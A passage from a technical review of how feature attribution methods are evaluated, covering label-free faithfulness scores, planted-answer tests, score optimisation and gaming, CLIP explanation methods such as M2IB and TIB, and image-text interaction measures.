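Each attribution is best on one score. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But keeping only its top two features gives an output of 1, a drop of 19, which is the worst sufficiency in the table. That low output also gives the last attribution the best comprehensiveness, because removing the third and fourth features leaves only the first and second.

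This model is fully known, so better data would not resolve the disagreement. A class label would not change any number in the table.

### What a score compares, rewards and averages

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which changes in the output count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. For example, comprehensiveness makes one comparison and gives a higher score the more the output falls, while insertion averages the outputs of many comparisons and infidelity averages squared errors. The researchers rewrite eight existing scores in terms of these choices, and each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

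They argue that more careful measurement cannot settle these choices, because an attribution could mean different things, for example that its top features are necessary or that they are sufficient. Once someone specifies the meaning, the attribution is either true or false of the model. The right score therefore depends on how people will use the explanation.

This account explains why scores can disagree even when they work perfectly, but in practice some of the disagreement is error. *EvalAttAI* (2023) cites a report that insertion and deletion appear to contradict each other, with methods that do well on one doing badly on the other. Huang and Chan found that their Grad-ELLM did slightly worse on insertion but well on their own corrected scores. They explain that its maps are dense, so a little noise can swap the order of words with similar attribution scores, and insertion depends entirely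 on that order.

### A refused loan

The choice of score for ranking attribution methods can determine which reasons a rejected borrower is given. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using a form of Shapley value to choose the reasons in a refusal notice. Their procedure takes the difference between the applicant's predicted log-odds of default and those of an approved reference profile, divides it among factors such as credit history, and gives the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

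Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the first two factors, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for enquiries, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

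Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this case. But if two factors can each trigger the same penalty, neither would get credit for it, as in the max model.

The legal rules settle part of the choice. One official example compares applicants with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, which supports using a reference profile near the threshold. The Wells Fargo illustration instead uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. The rules don't cover how to treat joint effects. The lender has complete access to the model, so a label wouldn't help it choose between the two notices. Someone has to decide whether a notice should divide up responsibility or point the applicant to the most useful correction.

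### Agreement with planted answers

In AttributionLab, Zhang, Li and colleagues used their hand-built network to test the scores as well as the attribution methods. They made a second version of the network in which any colour outside the planned set sends random signals to later layers. This imitates the erratic way that trained networks can respond to unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the planted answer, and again by each of three label-free scores. The table gives the rank correlation between each score's ranking and the ranking based on the planted answer.

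| Score | With erratic responses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N removes many random sets of N features and measures how closely the sum of their attribution scores tracks the change in output. Its ranking came closest to the planted one in both versions. With erratic responses, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the planted one.

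Unfamiliar inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because insertion reached only 0.42 without them. Another reason may be that insertion and deletion depend only on how the pixels are ranked, while the planted test also depends on the size of their scores. Suppose 20 of 100 pixels matter, and an attribution method gives each of them a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.9. The ranking is perfect, but only 22% of the total score falls on pixels that matter. The F1 is 0.36, well below AttributionLab's pass mark of 0.5.

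These correlations come from an artificial network and a few attribution methods, so the exact values may differ for other models.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, ran a similar comparison with trained networks. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class, and the networks classified about 99% of images correctly. The planted answer for each image was the shape's pixels. The researchers applied ten attribution methods to four networks and measured how well each label-free score correlated with the resulting maps' similarity to this answer.

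Average drop had the lowest correlation of all the scores, although it is widely used. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the class probability falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. Some researchers therefore use ADCC, which combines average drop with complexity (how much of the image the map highlights) and coherency (whether the map stays the same when recomputed on the masked image). On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere still scored comparably to real methods on both average drop and ADCC.

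The highest correlation came from Domeniconi and colleagues' score, ARCC, which replaces average drop in this composite with the removal test ROAD. ARCC is a harmonic mean, so one low component reduces the score sharply. If coherency is 0.9, complexity is 0.2 (which counts as 0.8) and ROAD is 0.71, ARCC is 0.80. If ROAD is 0.05 instead, ARCC falls to 0.13, while an ordinary average would be 0.58.

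ARCC also detects changes that ROAD misses. In one example, the researchers raised every value in a map to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.01 into 0.56 and spreads the highlighting over much more of the image. This did not change the pixels' ranking by value, so ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

Part of ARCC's success may come from the test images. ARCC penalises maps that highlight a large area, which would help on these images because many of the planted shapes were small, but might not help on others. On FunnyBirds, the collection of artificial birds, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good. The planted shape is also the right answer only if the networks used all of it, and a network might recognise a square by its corners.

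### Agreement with what helps people

A score could rank methods correctly by faithfulness without predicting which maps people find useful. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the class score.

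The researchers compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores on 150 correctly classified photographs from each of two datasets, ImageNet and a harder set of dog breeds. The scores were the pointing game, IoU and the share of maps whose box had an IoU above 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, their correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15, respectively. The correlations for Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on the dog breeds, ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

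All three scores measure plausibility by comparing maps with boxes drawn by human annotators. The study therefore does not test label-free scores, though people often cite its result against automatic scores in general.

The low correlations also have other possible causes. As few as two people saw each combination of photograph and explanation, so the measured accuracy was noisy. The maps also made little difference to it:

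| What people saw on ImageNet | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% |

These averages include photographs that the classifier got wrong and photographs altered to cause errors. If maps hardly affect people's accuracy, no score for maps can predict that accuracy well. The map of the most eye-catching object came from a program with no access to the classifier, yet it did about as well as Grad-CAM, so this task could not be used to distinguish a faithful map from one that merely outlines the object.

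*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested whether three label-free scores, deletion, insertion and µFidelity (a relative of Sensitivity-N), predicted how useful attribution maps were to people in practice. All three predicted usefulness poorly. The paper sets aside its ImageNet results because none of the maps there helped people more than having no map. The highlighted regions for the two classes in each comparison also looked more alike on ImageNet than on the other datasets. A map might therefore highlight the right place without showing what the model detected there.

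*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same finding, but it repeats the earlier results and is not an independent replication.

A score that predicts usefulness poorly may still measure faithfulness well, because a map can describe a model accurately in a form that nobody can use. But a hospital choosing an attribution method should not treat a good deletion score as evidence that the maps will help its doctors.

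### Searching for the highest score

A label-free score can be computed from the model and the input alone. An attribution method has access to both, so it can search directly for the attribution with the best score, without the usual theory of importance. Zhou and Shah (2022) did this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of top-ranked words.

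A 19-word sentence has more than 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try, so Zhou and Shah build the ranking one word at a time. They try each word in first place, then repeatedly extend each partial ranking with every remaining word and keep the 100 best, until they have placed every word. This took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only the best partial ranking at each step took 0.4 seconds and still scored better than LIME.

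Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search produced good explanations or only good scores. Using the approach of Zhou, Booth and colleagues' watermark test, they gave film reviews random labels and then inserted words or sentences, or replaced common words, to match the labels. They changed reviews of both classes. The first column of results below gives the score on ordinary reviews, and the other columns give the share of top-ranked words that were planted.

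| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Inserted words | Inserted sentences | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The score separates real methods from random ones but is much less reliable for ranking the real ones. Direct search had more than three times the plain gradient's score, yet the gradient was slightly better at finding inserted sentences. When only one class of reviews had inserted sentences, direct search did best, with 0.92 against 0.84 for LIME. Zhou and Shah suggest that this version of the test suits the score because removing the inserted sentence is what changes the prediction.

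They note that a method cannot optimize for planted answers in the same way, because researchers withhold them, just as they withhold the correct labels when testing a classifier. This is the clearest advantage of known answers over label-free scores, but it applies only to the kinds of importance that researchers know how to plant.

Recent methods optimise their explanations for label-free scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion curves and measures faithfulness by the difference between the areas under them, but it also tests how the maps respond to noise and to scrambled weights. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) criticise DiffIG, which replaces the straight line of Integrated Gradients with paths from an image generator and steers them with a reward trained on the same score used to evaluate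 the method. When its developers switched off the steering, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score. Kavak and Wachinger attribute the gain to averaging over many paths. The high score therefore did not show that the steering was useful.

### Raising a score without changing the explanation

Direct search raises the score by changing the explanation, but changing the model can also raise it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* places a wrapper around a text classifier to detect whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had them removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. It assigns full confidence to the class when the text contains only the highlighted words, and none when those words are missing.

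On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89. The score of random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. The wrapper can do this because ordinary use barely constrains how a model responds to texts with missing words.

Class labels do not prevent this kind of manipulation. The same paper tests EVAL-X, which relies on a separate evaluation model trained with class labels. The researchers chose ten words from each review that were typical of the predicted class in the training data, and used nothing from the classifier except its prediction. EVAL-X predicted the correct class from these words 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. Labels helped EVAL-X measure whether words suited a class, but not whether the classifier had used them.

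The wrapper is a greater threat to comparisons between models than to comparisons between attribution methods on one fixed model, where nobody can install it. But a developer who trained a model to score well on comprehensiveness could unintentionally produce a similar effect.

The paper argues that a benchmark exists to inspire optimisation, and points out that lowering the error rate on ImageNet required real progress in computer vision. Zhou and Shah similarly argue that anyone who accepts a score as the definition of a good explanation has no reason to use an explanation with a lower score. Both arguments are sound, but they imply that a score can't be both the goal of a method and the evidence that it succeeded. If a method optimises a score, a good result shows that the optimisation worked, and evidence of faithfulness has to come from a test that the method did not optimise.

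### Similarity as both goal and test

This applies directly to models that compare images with text, because the confidence drop measures the same similarity that M2IB is designed to keep high and that NIB divides among the features.

A method could get a good confidence drop without explaining anything about how CLIP works. For images, confidence drop has the same weakness as average drop, because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image intact and gets a drop of 0, better than any real method. Confidence increase would expose this map, because the similarity would never rise. For an eight-token caption, a program could find the best possible drop by trying all 70 ways to choose the four tokens that the test keeps.

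Huang and colleagues, whose TIB method is a later variant of M2IB, compared M2IB and NIB on RefCOCO. This dataset contains photographs with phrases that refer to particular objects, and human annotations mark each object's region.

| Test on RefCOCO | M2IB | NIB |
|---|---|---|
| Image confidence drop (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Image confidence increase | 45.52 | 48.16 |
| Text confidence drop (lower is better) | 1.02 | 1.21 |
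| Text confidence increase | 41.16 | 41.88 |
| Overlap with annotated regions (IoU, %) | 14.20 | 11.96 |

NIB has the better image drop, but M2IB overlaps more with the annotated regions. Neither result is strong enough to conclude that NIB is more faithful or that M2IB is more plausible.

NIB may have a lower drop only because its maps are broader. A broader map preserves more of the photograph, which tends to keep the similarity high, but it also extends outside the annotated region, which lowers the overlap. Both differences could therefore arise even if the two methods were equally good at identifying what CLIP relies on.

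The overlap has a different problem, because it can rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. Suppose the phrase is "man on the left" and the photograph shows two men. If CLIP has learned to match "man" but largely ignores "left", a faithful map highlights both men, while the annotation marks only the one on the left. A method that highlighted only that man would get a higher overlap, even though its map would not show that CLIP largely ignores "left".

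The difference in overlap may also be due to chance. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 2.18 points for M2IB and 2.05 for NIB. If the runs were independent, the difference of 2.24 points is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

A method that scored best on both tests would not necessarily be faithful. If an object fills 15% of a photograph, a map that highlights the whole photograph has an overlap of 15% and a drop of 0. On such photographs, this map would beat the average results of M2IB and NIB on both tests, although it contains no information about the model.

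Researchers could remove the advantage of broad maps by making both methods keep the same share of each image, much as Huang and Chan did for words. Any remaining difference in the drop would depend on which pixels each method kept. To find out which method is more faithful, they could adapt the watermark test to CLIP. They would train CLIP on image-caption pairs in which only a watermark predicts the caption, then check which method's maps highlight the watermark.

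## Whether a paired caption is a label in another form

M2IB and NIB need no class label because they use a caption instead, though one could object that the caption is itself a label. If so, it is ground truth only in the sense of the correct answer for an input, since it doesn't mark where the evidence lies in the image or record what the model relies on.

One reason not to call a caption a label is that people write captions for readers, before anyone thinks of using them to explain a model. Captions are also free-form text rather than choices from a fixed list of classes. And M2IB's formula doesn't require the caption to be true, so anyone can pair "a bear" with a photograph of a street and get an attribution map.

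On the other hand, the caption determines what the map is about, just as the chosen class does for a classifier. A caption such as "opacity in the left lower lung" may even contain more expert knowledge than a class label, because it gives both a finding and its location. If people read the map as showing where the described thing is, a wrong caption misleads them as a wrong class label would. Huang and colleagues, who developed TIB, treat captions in this way. They call the paired input "proxy supervision" and cite an estimate that more than half the clips in one large video collection have captions that do not match them.

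### Captions that do not fit the image

TIB stands for Tempered Information Bottleneck. It addresses misalignment, a mismatch in meaning between paired inputs. Huang and colleagues assume that a dataset mixes aligned and misaligned pairs, and they split the information that the retained image features Z give about the caption Y into three parts:

I(Z; Y) = φ · I_aligned + (1 − φ) · I_misaligned + I(Z; Y; S)

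Here φ is the share of aligned pairs, I_aligned and I_misaligned are the average mutual information within each group, and S records which group a pair belongs to. The last term is the information that comes from differences between the groups.

Suppose half the pairs in a collection are aligned, split equally between bears captioned "bear" and wolves captioned "wolf". The other half are misaligned, split equally between red logos captioned "click here" and blue logos captioned "buy now". Each image determines its caption, so the mutual information between images and captions is 2 bits. Telling bears from wolves contributes half a bit, and telling red logos from blue ones contributes another half. The remaining bit comes from telling animals from logos, which rules out two of the four captions. Only a quarter of the information comes from distinguishing between captions that describe their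 images, but the standard objective rewards all of it equally.

This argument does not apply directly to M2IB, which fits a separate mask to each pair, so a mismatched pair cannot affect the map for another. But a similar problem can occur within a single pair. M2IB closes its mask only where doing so reduces the information penalty by more than it reduces the similarity. Suppose noise has a similarity of 0.05 with a caption, a mismatched photograph has 0.18 and a matching one has 0.30. Closing the mask completely on the mismatched photograph would lower the similarity by 0.13. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the mask can let through up to 1.3 nats of information before the penalty exceeds that loss, so it can stay partly open and produce a map for a caption that does not fit.

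TIB weakens the fit for unreliable pairs. With e as the caption's embedding, d as its length and g(Z) as the embedding of the masked image, it minimises:

(d/2) · ln σ² + |e − g(Z)|² / (2σ²) + β · cost

A small network predicts the variance σ² from the image's features, and the caption influences this prediction through the error term during fitting. A large variance reduces the weight of the error, so compression matters more and the mask stays more closed. The logarithm prevents the variance from growing without limit. If d is 1, the best variance equals the squared error, so pairs with squared errors of 0.5 and 2 have weights 1/σ² of 2 and 0.5. The full method moderates these differences by multiplying the first two terms by a power of the variance, which it treats as a constant. It also uses σ as the scale of the noise that replaces masked features.

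A high variance could mean that a caption is difficult rather than wrong. To check this, Huang and colleagues used a language model to make correct captions harder. For example, "A busy bus station" became "A transit hub where numerous travellers are waiting, boarding, or moving between buses." The variance for these captions fell substantially with more fitting steps, while it stayed high for captions with incorrect content. So with enough fitting steps, the variance seems to distinguish difficult captions from incorrect ones.

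The evidence that real datasets contain distinct aligned and misaligned groups is weaker. The researchers fitted bell curves to CLIP's similarity scores for sampled pairs and assumed that the curve with the highest average represented the aligned pairs. But a low score may only mean that CLIP failed to recognise a correct caption. On two of the datasets, one or two curves were enough to fit the scores, and a single curve is no evidence of separate groups.

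### The test with altered phrases

Huang and colleagues also altered phrases from RefCOCO. One version removed one to three parts of the phrase, such as an attribute or an action. Another replaced one part with something from the same category. The table shows the overlap between the maps and the annotated regions (IoU, in %), averaged over five runs.

| Method | Original phrase | Parts removed | One part replaced | Relative fall, first to last |
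|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.89 | 7.42 | 5.36 | 40% |
| RISE | 10.65 | 8.91 | 6.48 | 39% |
| NIB | 11.96 | 9.72 | 7.08 | 41% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 13.48 | 11.18 | 8.26 | 39% |
| M2IB | 14.20 | 11.76 | 8.73 | 39% |
| TIB | 16.26 | 14.21 | 11.83 | 27% |

TIB has the highest overlap throughout, and its overlap falls the least. However, the results do not support the claim that the bottleneck's uniform objective causes the problem, because Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP fit no mask and their overlap falls by about the same proportion as M2IB's. A simpler explanation is that changing the phrase changes what CLIP responds to, which changes every method's map.

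Most of TIB's lead over M2IB is also present on the original phrases. TIB is 2.06 points ahead on those and 3.10 points ahead when one part is replaced. The standard deviations over the five runs are about 2 points for M2IB and 1 point for TIB, so the extra point could easily be due to chance. In an ablation, replacing the learned variance with a fixed one had a similar effect on both kinds of caption, lowering the confidence increase by 4.19 points for aligned captions and 4.05 points for captions with a replaced part. Reversing the learned variances lowered it more for the altered captions (8.40 points against 3.41), so the variances do contain some information about which captions are unreliable.

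The test's ground truth is the region that human annotators marked for the original phrase. If "man in the red shirt" becomes "man" and the photograph shows two men, a map that highlights both fits the new phrase but overlaps less with the annotated region. Some replacements were synonyms, so the new phrase could still be correct.

The test also cannot show whether TIB suppresses explanations for captions that do not fit, which is TIB's main purpose. Huang and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the annotation, so a faint map and a strong one with the same shape get the same score. A method even scores higher if it keeps highlighting the original object after the phrase has changed.

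### Whether a map for a wrong caption is an error

When a caption is wrong, a map can be faithful to the model and still highlight something the caption does not describe. Zhao and colleagues gave CLIP phrases such as "white horse" for photographs that contained a horse but not a white one. The similarity score was close to the score for "horse" alone, and the two maps were nearly identical. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP responds to the words of a phrase separately, so the horse accounts for most of the match even though the colour is wrong.

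If an image search for "white horse" returns a brown horse, the developer needs to know that CLIP matched the animal and gave little weight to its colour. The developer can see this from a map that highlights the horse, but not from a blank one. CLIP produces a similarity score whether or not the caption is true, and that score is worth explaining, just as a classifier's "cow" score for a photograph of sheep is.

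Suppression is more useful to someone who wants to find the object named in the caption. For that person, highlighting any region would be an error if there is no white horse. TIB's maps may therefore suit them better, but the maps could be less faithful to CLIP, because CLIP does not use the explanation method's learned variance to compute the similarity.

Signed scores can show a mismatch without erasing the map. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) scores each combination of a caption part and an image region. Scores between an object's name and its own box were positive in 97.1% of cases, while scores between the name and another object's box were negative in 65.6%. When the researchers replaced an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one, the attribution to the original object's region usually fell. M2IB cannot show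 this kind of evidence against a match because its scores are never negative.

Checking whether an explanation correctly locates a mismatch between a caption and its image again requires annotation. In *Mismatch Quest*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023) generated their training examples automatically, using language models to write plausible but wrong captions and other models to mark the relevant image regions. They tested on a human-curated set annotated with both the wrong words and the corresponding image regions.

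A caption counts as a label only when people use the map to locate what the caption describes. The caption then has to be true, and it plays the same role as a class label, with the same risk of error. When people use the map to explain a similarity score, the caption is part of the target output, so it only has to be the text that CLIP received, whether or not that text is correct.

### When the text makes the image unnecessary

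In models that answer questions about images, the text is part of the input, and the target output is usually the probability of the model's answer. The text can cause a different problem here, because the model may be able to answer the question from the text alone.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a patient's notes. Separate maps highlight areas of the lung and several words in the notes, which suggests that the model used both. But it relied on the phrase "common cold" and ignored the X-ray, in which a doctor sees no sign of pneumonia.

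Agarwal proposes replacing one modality with a neutral input and comparing the change in the model's output, Δf, with the change in that modality's explanation, ΔE. For some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0, a good method should satisfy:

ΔE ≥ α · Δf − β

This rule catches a method that overlooks an important modality, but not a method that credits an irrelevant one. If replacing the X-ray has no effect, Δf is 0 and any value of ΔE satisfies the inequality. The misleading lung map would pass, although Agarwal intends the rule to exclude such maps. The rule would also need an upper limit on ΔE when Δf is small.

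Removal tests are also unreliable under cross-modal redundancy, where either modality alone is enough for the model's answer. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) point out in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that deleting the right part of the image will not lower the model's confidence if the text can sustain it. A perfect map then gets the worst possible deletion score. In insertion tests, confidence is already high before any of the image is restored, so every map, even a random one, gets a perfect score.

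They illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and a human-drawn box around the racket. Deleting the boxed region barely affects the model's confidence. But the box is an annotation and does not prove that the model used the racket. Confidence may hold steady because the image and the text are each sufficient, or because the model relies on the text alone. In the second case, a map that highlights the racket would be unfaithful, and its poor score would be correct.

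Ky and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods and a random baseline on three datasets of questions about images, using three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They made one ranking by removing and restoring parts of the image and another by doing the same with words of the question. Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, was −0.06. The nine entries form 36 pairs, of which 17 were in the same order and 19 in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, and 0.50 on MMStar, which its developers designed to require the image.

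The researchers attribute the disagreement to redundancy. But a method may be good at ranking words and bad at ranking image patches, so both rankings of the methods could be right. With only nine entries, even the correlation of 0.50 is not statistically significant.

### Scoring the joint effect of image and text

Ky and colleagues propose to measure how much more, or less, the two modalities contribute together than separately. Let f(I, T) be the model's confidence in its own answer with image I and text T, and let ∅ stand for a missing input. For whole inputs, the interaction is:

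f(I, T) − f(I, ∅) − f(∅, T) + f(∅, ∅)

If either input is enough alone, the first three confidences are 1 and the last is 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model needs both, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the text is enough and the image is irrelevant, it is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. So the interaction can distinguish the two explanations of the flat curve in the tennis racket example.

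To score an attribution method, they compute this interaction for the patches and words it ranks highest. They reveal a growing share of these in an otherwise blurred image and blanked-out question, then gradually remove them from the complete input. The score is the average over all steps in both directions. It needs no class labels because it is based on the answer the model generated.

The score works as intended when a model needs both inputs, but it reverses the ranking when either is enough. Suppose the image has ten patches and the question has ten words, and the model outputs 1 if it receives either one key patch or one key word. An attribution that ranks both key features first has an interaction of −1 at every step from 10% onwards, so its average score over eleven steps from 0% to 100% is −0.91. An attribution that ranks them last reaches −1 only at the final step, so it scores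 −0.09 and appears better. If the model needs both features, the same attributions score 0.91 and 0.09, which ranks them correctly. Researchers could avoid the reversal by first computing the interaction for the whole inputs and then treating questions with a negative result separately.

Ky and colleagues validated their score against the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same four-term difference over many combinations of the other features. An input with about 2,000 features has too many combinations to compute, so they treated the top patches as one feature and the top words as another, and divided everything else into six mixed groups, which left 256 combinations. Over 200 examples, the score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with this index and took 11 seconds per example instead of 281.

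This shows that the shortcut approximates the index well, but not that either one identifies faithful attributions, because both use the same model, the same way of removing features and the same four-term difference. The reference is also computed from the model, and no one ran a test with planted features of known importance. Agarwal had called for that kind of test, using artificial tasks in which researchers know how much each modality contributes.

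The table gives the average scores in the benchmark, where higher is supposed to be better.

| Kind of method | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random | 0.073 |
| Designed for models that combine images and text | LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 |
| Designed for models that combine images and text | TAM | 0.081 |
| Gradient | Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| Gradient | Integrated Gradients | 0.089 |
| Gradient | Gradient times input | 0.090 |
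| Attention | Gradient-weighted Rollout | 0.099 |
| Attention | Rollout | 0.101 |
| Attention | AttnLRP | 0.102 |

Rollout combines attention weights across layers, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. The attention-based methods did best, while the two purpose-built ones barely beat random scores. Ky and colleagues conclude that these two mostly highlight conspicuous objects. For a question about scarves, for example, both highlighted a bright red mat.

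The differences are small, however. Random scores reach more than 70% of the best result, partly because the last step reveals or removes everything, which gives every method the same value. Rollout's success is also surprising, because it produces the same map whichever answer it is supposed to explain. And the benchmark computed Integrated Gradients with only 5 steps, although the method's developers recommend at least 20, so it may score better with more steps.

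The positive averages also give reason to doubt that redundancy was common in these datasets. If most questions had been answerable from either input alone, the average interaction would probably have been negative, even for random attributions. Redundancy can still be a serious problem on individual questions, but it may not be the main reason the image and text rankings disagreed.

Class labels are optional in this kind of calculation. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) used the same four-term difference with accuracy in place of confidence, so it requires class labels for the whole test set. It measures whether combining the modalities helps a model give correct answers, whereas the 2026 score measures whether the combination supports the model's answer, right or wrong.

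### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

A single interaction number can conceal redundancy and synergy that cancel each other out. Partial information decomposition separates them. It divides the information that an image X₁ and a text X₂ give about a target Y into redundant information R, which either input provides, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one provides, and synergistic information S, which is available only from both together. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the equations that connect these parts to mutual information:

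I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Subtracting the first two from the third leaves S − R. If a target has one bit that either input reveals on its own and another that requires combining them, then R and S are both 1 and the difference is 0. The difference is also 0 if all the information comes from the text.

Some cases are easy to solve because none of the parts can be negative. If the image, the text and the target all record the same coin toss, each mutual information is 1 bit, so R is 1 and the other parts are 0. If the image and text are independent coin tosses and the target records whether they differ, neither input alone gives any information about the target, but together they give 1 bit, so S is 1. In general, though, three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so researchers need an additional definition.

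Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measure synergy by comparing the real data with imaginary data that keep the relation between each input and the answer but allow the relation between the two inputs to vary. Synergy is the total information the two inputs give about the answer in the real data, minus the smallest total possible in any such imaginary data.

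They applied this to 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The target was each model's own prediction, so computing the parts did not require correct answers. To estimate what a model would predict from one modality, they replaced the other's embeddings with random noise with the same average and spread. They used correct answers only to measure accuracy, which they compared with synergy across the models. They also measured how much accuracy fell without the image.

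| Dataset | Correlation of synergy with accuracy | Correlation of synergy with the fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general reasoning) | 0.750 | 0.809 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot (invented content) | 0.357 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA (medical questions) | 0.432 | 0.400 |

On the first two datasets, models that combined image and text more were usually more accurate. The link was weaker on the other two, where models relied more on information unique to the text. The second column is not fully independent of the synergy estimate, which also uses predictions made with the image masked. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and depend on how they masked the inputs.

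Redundancy was consistently small in this study, including on POPE. RePOPE is a corrected version of POPE, so this is further evidence that redundancy is not the main cause of the contradictory rankings in Ky and colleagues' benchmark.

The results of such a decomposition depend heavily on where researchers apply it. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) studied two models layer by layer, with the task's correct label as the target. At the last layer, they attributed about 82% of the information to language alone and less than 2% to synergy. This need not contradict the high synergy that Xiu and colleagues found from the models' inputs. By the last layer, the positions that hold the question also contain information from the image, so much of what counts as "language" there originally came from the image.

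Their figures also call for caution. In the averages for the first model, synergy is nearly 6% of the total, not below 2%. The total for one kind of question is about 32 bits, but a choice among a million equally likely answers provides only about 20. The estimates may still be useful for comparing layers, but they cannot be literal amounts of information about the answer.

Such a decomposition describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset and does not score individual patches or words. It can indicate whether separate maps for image and text are likely to miss an important joint effect, but it cannot show whether either map is right. It also becomes unwieldy with more modalities. Two modalities give four parts, three give 18, and the six in a model like ImageBind would give more than 7 million. Wen and colleagues list this growth among the field's open problems.
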